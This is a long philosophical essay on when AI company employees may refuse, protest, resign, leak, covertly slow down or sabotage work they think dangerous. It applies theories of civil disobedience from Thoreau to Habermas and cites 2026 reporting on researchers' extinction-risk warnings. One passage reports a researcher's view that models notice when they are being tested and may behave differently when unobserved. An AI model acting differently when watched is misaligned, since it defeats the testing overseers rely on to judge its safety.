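# Civil disobedience and conscientious objection by AI company staff: how to judge refusal, protest, leaking and sabotage

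## The two theories and the acts they are asked to judge

An employee of an AI company may come to believe that the company is taking reckless risks with other people's lives. The employee can raise the matter with a manager, refuse a task, resign, join a protest, take documents to a regulator or a journalist, or even damage the system that seems dangerous. Two philosophical theories bear on this choice. The theory of civil disobedience concerns conscientious breaches of law that aim to change a law, policy or practice. The theory of conscientious refusal, or conscientious objection, concerns people who decline an order or requirement because their conscience forbids it, whether or not they hope to change anything.

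The employers are mostly frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their staff fear that such a model could help a small group carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could behave in harmful ways that its developers fail to notice or cannot stop. They also see the companies racing one another, which leaves less time for testing. Colleagues with the same information often judge the danger smaller, or think it safer for a careful company to stay in the race than to leave it to others. The alarmed employee is therefore acting on a disputed prediction, whereas the protesters in the classic literature mostly opposed things that were already happening openly.

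### Where the ideas come from

The American writer Henry David Thoreau refused for years to pay his state's poll tax in protest against slavery, the extermination of Native Americans and the war with Mexico, and a constable took him to jail for it in 1846. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he defended himself in a lecture in 1848 and an essay in 1849, and the essay first carried the title "Civil Disobedience" in 1866, four years after his death. In *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience*, Thoreau argued that a person may have other concerns than fighting every wrong, but must not give practical support to a wrong, and should break the law if it makes him "the agent of injustice to another". He objected that the official remedies "take too much time, and a man's life will be gone." He also agreed that a corporation has no conscience, but added that "a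 corporation of conscientious men is a corporation with a conscience", a remark that fits an employee better than a taxpayer.

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee's *Expert Report* to a Canadian court (2023) notes that Mohandas Gandhi, who led campaigns against British rule in India, drew on Thoreau. Gandhi was much stricter than Thoreau about method. In *Satyagraha and Duragraha*, a collection of his statements, he held that disobedience is civil only if it is sincere, respectful, restrained and free of hatred. A practitioner of satyagraha (his word for nonviolent direct action) first approaches the authorities, then appeals to public opinion and states his case calmly to anyone who will listen, and only then resorts to direct action. At his 1922 trial for exciting disaffection against the colonial government, Gandhi pleaded guilty. *The Great Trial*, a record of the hearing, reports that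 he told the judge he was not asking for mercy and invited "the highest penalty". He also accepted blame for violence in Bombay and at Chauri Chaura, although he had preached nonviolence throughout.

The third figure is Martin Luther King Jr., the American civil rights leader. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) listed four steps in a nonviolent campaign: collecting the facts, negotiating, self-purification and direct action. In Birmingham, Alabama, merchants had promised during negotiations to take down humiliating racial signs, and local leaders suspended all demonstrations in return, but the signs stayed up. Self-purification meant workshops in which volunteers asked themselves whether they could endure jail and take blows without hitting back. King wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness ...". He did not think persuasion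 alone would be enough. He wanted direct action to create a crisis that would push the city into negotiating.

### Rawls's definition

Later writers usually start from the account that the American philosopher John Rawls gave in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), if only to attack it. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from that book, defines civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change the law or government policy. Rawls was writing about a nearly just democracy where some serious injustices still occur and citizens accept the constitution as legitimate. Such citizens have a duty to comply with the laws the majority enacts and a duty to oppose injustice, and sometimes they cannot do both.

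Civil disobedience has to break a law, but not necessarily the law the protesters oppose. People who oppose a foreign policy may have no way to disobey it, so they trespass or break traffic rules instead. It also wouldn't make sense to commit treason to object to a harsh treason law. Civil disobedience differs from bringing a test case, because the protesters would go on opposing the law even if the courts upheld it.

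The act is conscientious if it comes from a sincere and serious conviction. Rawls calls it political because it addresses the majority and appeals to principles of justice that the community already shares. Religious belief or personal morality may support the protester's case, but the justification cannot rest on them or on self-interest alone.

Publicity means that protesters act openly and with fair notice, and Rawls compares the act to a public speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several demands that writers treat as one: acting in the open, giving one's name, warning the authorities first and taking responsibility for the act. Critics have rejected the demand for a warning because police who know about a planned trespass will prevent it. Some would also allow secrecy during the act, as long as the person takes responsibility afterwards.

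Rawls gives two reasons for nonviolence. Injuring people is incompatible with addressing them, because civil disobedience may warn but "is not itself a threat". Nonviolence also helps someone who is breaking one law to show fidelity to law, meaning respect for the legal system as a whole. He does not discuss damage to property, and scholars disagree about whether it counts as violence.

Protesters show fidelity to law mainly by being willing to accept the legal consequences. Part of Rawls's argument is that it is hard to convince other people that one is acting from conscience, "or even to be sure of this before oneself", and accepting punishment serves as a pledge of sincerity. Protesters may still contest the charge in court, and they need not agree that they deserve the punishment. Rawls contrasts them with the militant, who thinks the whole system is deeply unjust and may therefore try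 to escape the penalty.

### Rawls's conditions of justification

An act can meet the definition and still be wrong. Rawls sets three conditions for such an act to be right. These are presumptions and allow exceptions in unusual cases.

1. The injustice is substantial and clear. Rawls is thinking of a minority that cannot vote, own property or practise its religion, where anyone can see the wrong without studying how institutions work. He would normally exclude tax and economic policy, because judgments there depend on speculation and statistics, and self-interest easily distorts them. Estimates of the danger from an AI model are closer to the tax case in this respect, even though lives are at stake.
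2. Ordinary appeals to the majority, made in good faith, have failed. Rawls does not ask protesters to exhaust every legal means, since one could always make another speech. It is enough that past attempts have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic. In extreme cases, such as a ban on the religion of a defenceless minority, there may be no duty to try legal means first.
3. Groups with equally strong claims hold back if disobedience by all of them at once would do lasting damage to a just constitution. Rawls suggests that they come to an understanding about who protests and when, although he doubts that the problem will arise often.

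He adds that protesters must make some allowance for injury to innocent third parties, but he does not say how much. This gap is serious for AI staff, because almost anything they do could help or harm third parties.

Rawls treats whether the act has a reasonable prospect of doing good as a question of prudence, separate from whether it is justified. A person may have every right to disobey and still be unwise to do it, for instance if the only result will be harsh retaliation. Other writers think disobedience is justified only if it has a good chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that disobedience can seem most defensible when the situation looks hopeless, and that even a delay may spare some victims.

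One worry is that people will disagree about whether the conditions hold and then do as they like. Rawls accepts that each person must decide and remains accountable for the decision, but they must base it on shared political principles, not on private interests or narrow political allegiances. He also warns that a theory of this kind identifies the relevant considerations and helps to weigh them, but will not settle actual cases by itself.

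### How conscientious refusal differs

Conscientious refusal, as Rawls defines it, is noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order. One of his examples is a soldier who refuses an order that he thinks clearly violates the moral law of war. The soldier answers the officer who gave the order and does not appeal to the public. He may not hope to change how the army fights, and he would have preferred never to get the order. His reasons may be religious, or they may be the same principles of justice that a civil disobedient would cite. He does not have to try other channels first, because nobody has to carry out an inherently evil command while waiting for an appeal to higher authority.

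If the same soldier sat down in front of the gates of his base to turn the public against the war, that would be civil disobedience, and the three conditions would apply. Rawls admits that there is no sharp line in practice between civil disobedience and conscientious refusal, and that one act can have strong elements of both. He calls hidden noncompliance conscientious evasion, as when people secretly broke the laws that required the return of fugitive slaves.

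The difference matters a good deal to an AI company's staff. An engineer whose manager assigns her the dangerous work can say that she will not carry out a grave wrong, a plea that Thoreau and Rawls would both recognise. She needs a further argument if she wants to stop her colleagues from doing that work.

### Later theorists, and acts that are not civil

Rawls was writing about governments, and his account may not carry over to a company. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* reports that some theorists don't count protest against the decisions of private bodies, such as banks or trade unions, as civil disobedience, while others answer that such a protest can also challenge the legal system that permits those decisions. This answer suits an employee of an AI company whose complaint is partly that the law lets the company run the risk. Rawls's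 theory also leaves out the obligations people acquire by joining private associations, though he says these are of "immense significance". That is a large omission here, because an employee has signed a contract and drawn a salary.

Four later theorists revised parts of this account. Ronald Dworkin (1989), in *On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience* (first published in The New York Review in 1968), considered the state's duties and argued that changing the law or the sentence may be better than simply prosecuting people who disobey draft laws out of conscience. In a later paper, *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, he sorted disobedience by the kind of conviction behind it. Joseph Raz weakened the case for treating nonviolence as a test by pointing out that a lawful strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than minor vandalism. Brownlee removed advance warning, nonviolence and fidelity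 to law from the definition and made conscientious conviction central. Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist*, argued that people who live with injustice can have a duty to resist it, sometimes through principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive, which she calls uncivil disobedience.

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we separate what civil disobedience is from when it is right. An act may fail to be civil and still be right. Rawls says that militant action is surely justified in some circumstances, though he does not consider those cases, and he denies that civil disobedience is the only defensible form of dissent in a democracy. Brownlee treats nonviolence as a general condition for an act to be defensible, not as part of the definition of civil disobedience. Edward Snowden, who secretly copied and leaked classified files on surveillance by the US National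 Security Agency, is a standard test case. Some theorists call his act civil because he later took responsibility for it and defended it in public. Others call covert acts uncivil and leave open whether any given one was right.

Conversely, an open, peaceful and sincere protest can rest on a factual mistake. The label still has some use, because someone who acts in secret cannot point to openness and acceptance of punishment as proof of sincerity, and so has to give people other reasons to trust the act.

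### The acts

Seven kinds of act are open to the alarmed employee. They run roughly from the mildest to the gravest.

1. Internal objection means telling a manager, a safety team or the board that the work is dangerous.
2. Refusal means openly declining a task. Rawls's soldier is the nearest model, although the order here comes from an employer and the employee is free to leave.
3. Resignation means giving up the job, either quietly or with a public statement of the reasons.
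4. Open protest covers petitions, walkouts and sit-ins. Much of it is lawful. A peaceful sit-in that breaks the law of trespass comes close to Rawls's definition, especially if the protesters are also asking the government to act.
5. Disclosure means giving inside information about a danger or wrong to someone outside the company, with or without authorisation. Some inside information is hazardous, in that it would help someone cause serious harm. The plainest example is a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run it.
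6. A covert slowdown means secretly doing worse or less work than one could, while appearing to cooperate. It fails the publicity condition from the start, and it resembles conscientious evasion more than refusal.
7. Sabotage means deliberately damaging or corrupting the employer's systems, data, equipment or product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the forms of uncivil disobedience, and lists leaks there too.

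The order reflects how secretive each act usually is and how much damage it usually does. Raz's ambulance strike is a reason not to rely too heavily on that order. A resignation could do real harm if the person leaving was the only one who understood a safety system, and publishing a dangerous model's weights could do far more harm than wrecking the machine that held them.

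## Working out which rule is broken: law, contract or company policy

Rawls limits his theory to disobedience against "legitimately established democratic authority". A company is not a democracy, and most employees who defy a manager break no law. An alarmed employee therefore needs to know which rule she would be breaking before she can apply any of these theories.

A citizen's duty to comply with the law, as Rawls describes it, does not depend on her having agreed to it, while an employee's duties to her employer come mostly from an agreement that she can usually end by leaving.

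### Sorting the acts

One act can break several rules, and the details depend on the country and the contract, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Rule broken | Typical acts | What the employee has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| None | Objecting to a manager, resigning with proper notice, signing most petitions | Only the act's effects on other people |
| Company policy | Refusing an assigned task, publishing research without approval | Defying an instruction she had agreed to follow |
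| Contract | Revealing confidential information, walking out during working hours, a covert slowdown | Breaking a promise |
| Civil law | Passing on trade secrets | Breaking a promise and infringing a legal right of the company |
| Criminal law | Theft, entering computer systems without permission, corrupting data, trespass in many places | Breaking a law that binds everyone |

Disclosure can fall almost anywhere in the table. Telling a regulator about a failed safety test may break no rule if a whistleblower law covers it. Telling a journalist the same thing probably breaches a confidentiality clause. Revealing the details of a training method may infringe a trade secret, meaning valuable information the company has taken steps to keep secret. If the employee got those details from a system she had no permission to enter, she may also have committed a crime.

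The dispute between Google and Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, was about company policy. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Gebru had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw it or take her name off it, saying it did not meet the company's bar for publication. Gebru called this a smokescreen for stifling criticism. Her departure was widely reported as a firing, though Google maintains she resigned.

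Christopher Wylie revealed that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy where he had worked, had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. Katyal notes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that he risked liability for violating his nondisclosure agreements, which are contracts.

An employee who breaks only a policy or a contract has to justify breaking a promise. People do this for good reasons without any theory of lawbreaking. Someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret, for example, may tell it if the friend is about to hurt somebody. The employee should ask what she promised, how much harm would follow if she kept her word, and whether she could prevent that harm by breaking less of the promise. She doesn't have to show fidelity to law or invite punishment, since she is not defying a law that a majority enacted.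 A covert slowdown is harder to defend, because she also deceives people who rely on her work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "rule departure", in which an official deliberately doesn't carry out a duty for reasons of conscience. This may serve the aims of the office better than strict compliance would. The usual examples are public officials and jurors, but a safety tester does something similar if she refuses to approve a model because the deadline leaves too little time for proper testing.

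### Walzer and the Flint strike

The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that civil disobedience could be aimed at a company. His 1969 essay "Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority", reprinted in his book *Obligations* (1970), used the example of the 1936–37 sit-down strike at General Motors in Flint, Michigan.

*From Labor Sit-Downs to Civil Rights Sit-Ins* (Scheuerman 2024) describes how many American companies defied the Wagner Act, a 1935 statute that guaranteed workers the right to form unions and bargain collectively. Workers responded by occupying their workplaces, which kept employers from bringing in replacements. They held 583 sit-down strikes of at least a day between 1936 and 1939. Strikers at Flint and elsewhere fiercely resisted when police or national guardsmen tried to remove them, but the 1936–38 wave caused no deaths and little property damage.

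Walzer starts from the fact that liberal theories of civil disobedience assume a democracy. General Motors ran its plants despotically, so he compared the strikers to people who protest illegally under an authoritarian government. But the strikers also lived in a democratic state, and they did not reject its authority. They could rebel against the company and remain loyal citizens because they challenged "only those corporate authorities that the state (sometimes) protects".

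He did not think that every occupation would qualify. In Scheuerman's summary, the Flint strikers met five conditions:

1. They made a persuasive case that conditions at work were repressive.
2. Their aims were democratic, and they had proposals for changing how the company made decisions.
3. They had exhausted the formal channels.
4. They kept coercion to a minimum, and what violence they used was mostly defensive.
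5. They repeatedly said that they were willing to negotiate a settlement.

*More on Civil Disobedience*, a comment in Dissent on Walzer's view, agreed that the definition should be widened to include mildly coercive acts of this sort. The US Supreme Court had been much harsher in 1939, when it ruled that Fansteel, a metals company, need not rehire its sit-down strikers, even though the company had itself broken labour law. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that such a seizure was "not essentially different from an assault" on the company's officers.

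Hughes exaggerated, but the ruling exposes a weakness in Walzer's argument. A company's power to order people off its premises comes from the state's property law, so anyone who occupies a factory defies the state as well as the company. The strikers could fairly say that breaking one property rule is very different from rejecting the government, but they still had to justify breaking it.

Fansteel also helps explain why philosophers neglected the workplace. In the 1960s segregationists cited the ruling against Black students who sat in at lunch counters, and the students' lawyers responded by stressing free expression and civil rights and distancing themselves from the strikers. Scheuerman argues that Rawls's theory reproduced this separation, although there is no evidence that Rawls knew or cared about the strikes. The theory omits employers partly because of the lawyers' sensible strategy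 in court.

Some of Walzer's conditions apply easily to AI company staff, who can also try formal channels, limit coercion and offer to negotiate. But the Flint workers were complaining about their own treatment and had a statute on their side, whereas AI staff are often very well treated and object to a danger to strangers that the law may allow. Walzer's condition that the aims be democratic is also hard for them to meet. If a few researchers block a model on their own judgment, they move the decision from one small unelected group to an even smaller one. A demand for outside inspection of the model comes much closer to meeting that condition.

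### The company as a private government

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson later gave a fuller account of corporate authority in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015). She argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. It is private if the people giving the orders can treat those orders as none of their subordinates' business. She argues that most American workplaces fit this description, and compares the chief executive to a dictator and dismissal to exile.

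Anderson also argues that the state supplies the default terms of employment, and that most workers don't negotiate the employer's authority over them. In the United States, the default terms let an employer fire someone for almost any reason. If Anderson is right, a company can't defend its authority as the outcome of a purely private bargain.

American labour law gives employees little standing on questions of public safety. Crain (2024), in *Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work*, explains that federal law protects workers who act together over their pay, hours and conditions. It generally does not protect nurses who protest only for their patients' sake, and it protects bus drivers who raise the safety of schoolchildren only if their own safety or pay is also at issue. By the same reasoning, AI researchers who protest together about their hours are protected, but if they protested solely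 about a danger to the public, their employer could fire them even if the protest was lawful.

Anderson is mainly defending the people who take the orders. Someone on another continent who might die in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start takes no orders from the AI company, so the company isn't a government over that person in Anderson's sense. But Anderson also says a matter is private from people if their interests have no standing in decisions about it, and the company's decisions are private from outsiders in this sense unless the law gives them a say.

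### Leaving, and having agreed to the terms

The comparison between a company and a state is weakest on consent. Few people agreed to their country's laws, and leaving is hard, but an AI engineer chose her employer, signed a contract, took the salary and can resign. The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* lists similar questions from Anderson's critics, including whether dissatisfied workers can simply quit and whether people often consent to unequal relationships.

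Anderson answers that a right to leave does not abolish authority, just as Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Anderson also uses the example of coverture, the old legal rule under which a married woman lost control of her property and earnings. Even if the law had let wives divorce at will and negotiate the terms before marrying, women would still have had good reason to object to the default terms, although each wife had agreed to marry.

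These answers are good for a warehouse worker but weaker for AI staff, since Anderson concedes that people at the top of a corporate hierarchy do negotiate their terms. A researcher whom several companies want to hire has a real choice, though less of one if every rival is building the same kind of model. She should be cautious about comparing herself to the subject of a dictatorship.

The employer has some claim on her, and it matters what that claim rests on. Loyalty is the vaguest candidate. The Employment Law Group, a US law firm, says that employees owe a legal duty of loyalty and assumes an equally strong ethical one. The philosopher Ronald Duska denies that there is any such moral duty. *Loyalty in business?* (2002) reconstructs his argument as the claim that loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and that employment does not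 demand it. On this view, according to a summary from Oxford University Press, the whistleblower's real conflict is between what he owes society and what he owes himself, given the reprisals he can expect. The philosopher Robert Larmer argues instead that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer.

Duska's first premise seems too strong, because people can be loyal to a team that also pays them. But even if his argument succeeds, an employer can still appeal to the employee's promise of confidentiality, which she made freely and which may outlast the job. It can also appeal to its property rights, which she must respect whether or not she ever worked there. Resigning would therefore release her from the duty to do the work, but it would give her no new right to take files or damage machines.

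A company may have weakened its claim by abandoning the promises on which it recruited her. Crain describes Google employees who joined partly because of its commitment to ethical technology and its opposition to internet censorship in China. They then learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for the Chinese market that some of them had unknowingly worked on. Crain argues that a company that uses its mission to attract staff makes the mission part of their pay, because people accept lower wages for work they believe in. Abandoning it is then like cutting their pay, and labour law should protect a protest against it. Crain is proposing a different reading of the law, which would still leave a company free to announce a new mission and follow that instead.

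The moral point holds even if courts never accept the proposal. An employee who joined because the company promised to put safety ahead of speed has less reason to be loyal once it breaks that promise. How much less depends on how definite the promise was, because managers and staff can sincerely disagree about whether a company is still developing AI "responsibly". She also still has duties to other people, so the company's broken promise wouldn't justify publishing the model's weights if that would endanger the public.

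Two replies to the argument from exit and consent apply however the company treats its staff, and they are enough to show that "you can always quit" does not settle the matter. First, if the employee leaves, the danger to outsiders remains, and someone less worried may take over her work. Second, the people in danger signed no contract and drew no salary, so her consent can't waive their claim to safety.

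They don't show that she may do whatever would stop the work. Many lawful activities, from driving to running a chemical plant, put strangers at risk without asking each of them, and democracies use safety law to decide how much risk is acceptable. If legislators have understood the danger and allowed it, an employee who blocks the model overrides them as well as her employer. If legislators lack facts that the company holds, she has a strong reason to get those facts to them. The people at risk never agreed to let her decide for them either, so their lack of consent is a clearer reason to warn them than to sabotage the work.

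### Direct and indirect disobedience

Direct disobedience means breaking the rule one objects to. Rosa Parks broke the bus segregation ordinance in Montgomery, Alabama, because she opposed it. Indirect disobedience means breaking some other rule in protest, as in Rawls's example of trespassing to protest a foreign policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars prefer the direct kind because the public can see at once what the protest is about. Most accept both, since nobody can directly disobey a wrong such as police brutality.

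AI staff usually have no law to disobey directly. Unless the company has violated a safety law, it is allowed to train and release the model, and staff can't disobey a permission. If they break the law in protest, they will nearly always do so indirectly, by breaking a law they don't object to. They can still disobey the company directly. An engineer does so when she refuses an order to work on the model, and so does a researcher who breaks a confidentiality clause because she objects to its hiding a danger. Someone who occupies the lobby disobeys the company indirectly, because she doesn't object to its rules about lobbies.

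Indirect lawbreaking is harder to justify in one respect. Parks could say that the ordinance was unjust and that nobody should have obeyed it. An employee who breaks into a restricted system to protest against a model probably supports the law against computer misuse, and would want it enforced against anyone who tried to steal the weights, so she can't defend the breach by attacking that law. She has to show that the danger is serious and that breaking this rule would help to reduce it. She also couldn't count on a trial to test the rules on AI, because the court would be ruling on the computer offence.

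A legal model can still be unsafe. Ryan and colleagues report that Orr and Davis interviewed 21 people who work on AI and found that they first considered whether their actions were legal, with many putting ethics second. Legality is a poor guide to dangers that legislators have not yet considered. An employee who thinks the law is too weak has a complaint against the legislature as well as the company, and she can take it to lawmakers without breaking any rule if she leaves out confidential information.

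## Deciding whether the danger is grave enough and well enough known

Rawls reserves civil disobedience for "substantial and clear injustice", chiefly violations of basic liberties and fair opportunity. The danger from an AI model might be more substantial than any wrong he had in mind, since the worst forecasts are of human extinction. But it is much less clear, because well-informed people disagree about its size and nobody can point to it the way people could point to a segregated bus.

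### What AI staff say about the danger

Warnings from inside AI companies became much blunter in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

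Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings days before Hubinger did, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. By early October, more than 1,000 employees had backed a petition for "pacing the frontier", according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*.

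In November the disagreement was mostly about what to do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could ever be safe to release. Some insiders thought researchers would learn to control such models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Staff also debated whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

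Better testing may not settle the argument. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who thinks models now notice so much about their situation that researchers are losing the ability to see how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. If Selsam is right, a clean test result is weak evidence of safety, but an employee can't treat it as evidence of danger or as proof that the model is hiding something.

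This testimony deserves considerable weight. The speakers know the systems, and many have a financial reason to play down the danger. Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most elite researchers. But the 10% figure is a personal judgment, not a measured frequency. Two dozen anonymous sources also can't show what most employees think, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to journalists. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests the unease is widespread, although someone can want a slower pace without expecting a catastrophe.

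Staff can believe in the danger without thinking their employer is reckless. Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger, but one stayed and the other left.

### Whether imposing a risk is an injustice

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say the man still wronged the stranger. So imposing a risk on someone can wrong them even if no harm follows, though ordinary driving doesn't wrong the people it puts at risk. Whether a risk is unjust seems to depend on how large it is, what the people exposed to it get in return, whether they had any say and how easily it could have been avoided.

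AI development exposes people to risks they haven't agreed to, and those risks are large if Hubinger and Nanda are anywhere near right. The same people might benefit greatly, for example from cures for deadly diseases, but these benefits are still mostly promises.

Rawls's theory can accommodate this complaint, because his list of basic liberties includes freedom from physical assault. The complaint has more trouble meeting his requirement that the injustice be clear. Hardly anyone thinks a private company may impose a 10% chance of extinction on the world without asking, but many people deny that the chance is 10%. The dispute is therefore mainly factual, much like the disputes over tax policy that Rawls leaves to ordinary politics.

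The employee can reasonably reply that recklessness depends on what the company believes. A driver who thinks his brakes have a one in ten chance of failing and drives past a school anyway wrongs the children, even if the brakes work. If the people running an AI company put the risk near 10% and carry on, she can object without settling the experts' dispute.

The company will answer that stopping would not remove the risk. If a less careful rival would build the same model a few months later, the company adds little danger and may even reduce it. This is a serious answer, but every competing company can give it, and if they all do, the public bears the whole risk while no company admits to imposing it. The answer is more believable if the company also presses for rules that bind both itself and its rivals.

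Her case is much stronger if she can prove that the company has hidden something than if she has only a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Rawls thinks disobedience should preferably target wrongs that "obstruct the path to removing other injustices". Concealing a failed safety test from regulators is such a wrong because it denies legislators facts they need, and it is wrong whether the true risk is 10% or 0.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Rawls's limit may be too narrow, since people can have legitimate reasons to disobey for the sake of transparency or security.

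### Dworkin on nuclear missiles

Philosophers faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when protesters tried to stop NATO from stationing new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. The protesters feared a catastrophe that might never come, and governments replied that the missiles made war less likely. Dworkin discussed the protests at a conference of the German Social Democratic Party in Bonn in 1983, and his paper *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest* appeared in his *A Matter of Principle* (1985). He wanted a working theory that people on both sides of the missile debate could use, so he asked what kind of conviction the protesters held rather than whether it was true.

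Integrity-based disobedience means refusing to do what one's conscience forbids. Dworkin's example is a person who refuses to hand over an escaped slave, even though American law before the Civil War required it. We can't expect such a person to wait for the next election, because they have to decide immediately whether to hand the slave over.

Justice-based disobedience opposes a policy that wrongs some people, typically a minority that the majority exploits or oppresses. The civil rights sit-ins are the obvious example.

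People engage in policy-based disobedience when they believe a policy is foolish or dangerous for everyone, including the majority. Dworkin put the missile protests in this category. *A Tolerated Margin of Mess?* gives a country's energy mix as another example of what he meant by policy.

Dworkin also distinguished persuasive from nonpersuasive strategies. Protesters using a persuasive strategy make the majority listen to their arguments and hope that it will change its mind. Those using a nonpersuasive strategy make the policy more burdensome until the majority gives it up, whatever it thinks of the arguments. Markovits's *Democratic Disobedience* (2005) explains that Dworkin saw persuasion in the civil rights movement, where white Americans proved unwilling to impose segregation in the face of open, organised resistance.

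Coercion is hardest to defend in protests over policy, because the protester concedes that the majority may decide. A victim of segregation can say that no majority has the right to impose it, so making it harder to maintain takes away nothing the majority was entitled to. Someone who merely thinks the missiles are unwise accepts that voters and their representatives may choose how to defend the country. If he blocks the roads until the government gives in, he substitutes his own judgment of the common good for theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics, including Dworkin, have likened this to "blackmail".

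It also reports Robert Goodin's reply that the line between justice and policy is flimsy and arbitrary. Goodin has a point, since a decision about energy can kill people who had no say in it. But the distinction still matters, because a protester who says "you have no right to do this" is making a different claim from one who says "you are making a mistake", and only the first has a ready answer to the charge of blackmail.

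### Habermas and the decision nobody can reverse

The dispute over the missiles lasted four years and broke up West Germany's governing coalition (Specter, 2012, *Civil Disobedience, Constitutional Patriotism, and Modernity*). The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended the missile protests, arguing that civil disobedience can uphold democratic principles (Habermas, 1985). A parliament can follow every procedure and still enact something illegitimate, and the citizens who notice first may have no quicker way than disobedience to make it reconsider. He called civil disobedience "the guardian of legitimacy" and thought a mature democracy would treat it as a normal part of political life.

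He also doubted that a bare majority could settle a question that no later majority could reopen. Losing minorities accept defeat partly because they may win next time, and after a nuclear war there might be no next time. Dworkin's classification does not account for this. The argument applies to AI if the danger is extinction or a permanent loss of control, but not if it is a cyberattack from which a country could recover.

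Habermas limits the means a frightened minority may use. Zoll and Schäfer (2025), discussing German climate protesters who blocked roads, quote his definition of civil disobedience as a public, morally grounded protest that can't rest only on private beliefs or self-interest. The protest is also symbolic and appeals to the majority's reason and sense of justice. His view therefore supports an AI researcher who sits down in public outside her employer's office to demand a law, but not one who secretly disables a model.

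Markovits takes a position between his and Dworkin's. Protesters may not force a democracy to change course, but they may sometimes force it to reconsider, for instance if the main parties and the press have ignored an option with significant public support and lawful protest has failed to put it on the agenda. In the early 1960s the leaders of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rejected civil disobedience because they thought it undemocratic to force a minority view on the government. In the 1980s they endorsed it because they believed the government was making nuclear decisions undemocratically. The missiles they opposed arrived anyway, but Markovits counts it as a success that the Conservative government had to defend its policy in public after the Labour Party fought the 1983 election on unilateral disarmament, even though Labour lost badly. He thinks the justification lapses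 once voters and legislators have properly taken up the question, even if they decide to keep the policy.

This standard is hard for AI staff to meet, because politics has not ignored the subject. In 2026 calls for a pause grew louder in Congress, the press covered the danger heavily, and President Trump called the proposed slowdown a "HOAX", as Wright reports. Staff can still complain that legislators are debating the danger without facts that only the companies have. Markovits similarly bases his case for disobedience over the Vietnam War partly on the government's dishonesty about how the war was going.

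### Policy, justice or integrity

One can argue that the objection is about policy, because extinction would kill the executives and their children too, so the company isn't exploiting a minority for everyone else's benefit. People disagree about how to weigh the danger against new medicines, or against the chance that China builds superintelligence first, and democracies settle such trade-offs through elections and regulation. On this view, staff may try to persuade the public but shouldn't try to make AI development too expensive to continue.

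The case for calling the danger from AI a matter of justice is stronger than the one the missile protesters had. West Germans could vote out a government that accepted the missiles, whereas people in Peru or Nigeria have no vote over an American company or the laws that govern it. They share the risk while investors and staff take much of the early profit. Some of the dangers would also fall unequally. An engineered disease, for example, would probably kill the most people where health care is weakest.

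Coercive tactics are easier to defend when the wrong is an injustice. Dworkin allows them against serious injustice if persuasion has no real hope of success and the tactics are likely to work without backfiring. Lai and Lim argue that everyone should bear a fair share of the burden of tackling injustice, so a movement may sometimes impose burdens on people against their will. But their argument assumes there is an injustice, so it can't help an employee who is still unsure whether there is one.

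The simplest case is refusal on grounds of integrity. An engineer who refuses to train a model that she thinks may kill people is objecting only to her own part in the work, so her refusal can be right even if the company's plans don't change. But that objection doesn't justify stopping her colleagues from doing the work.

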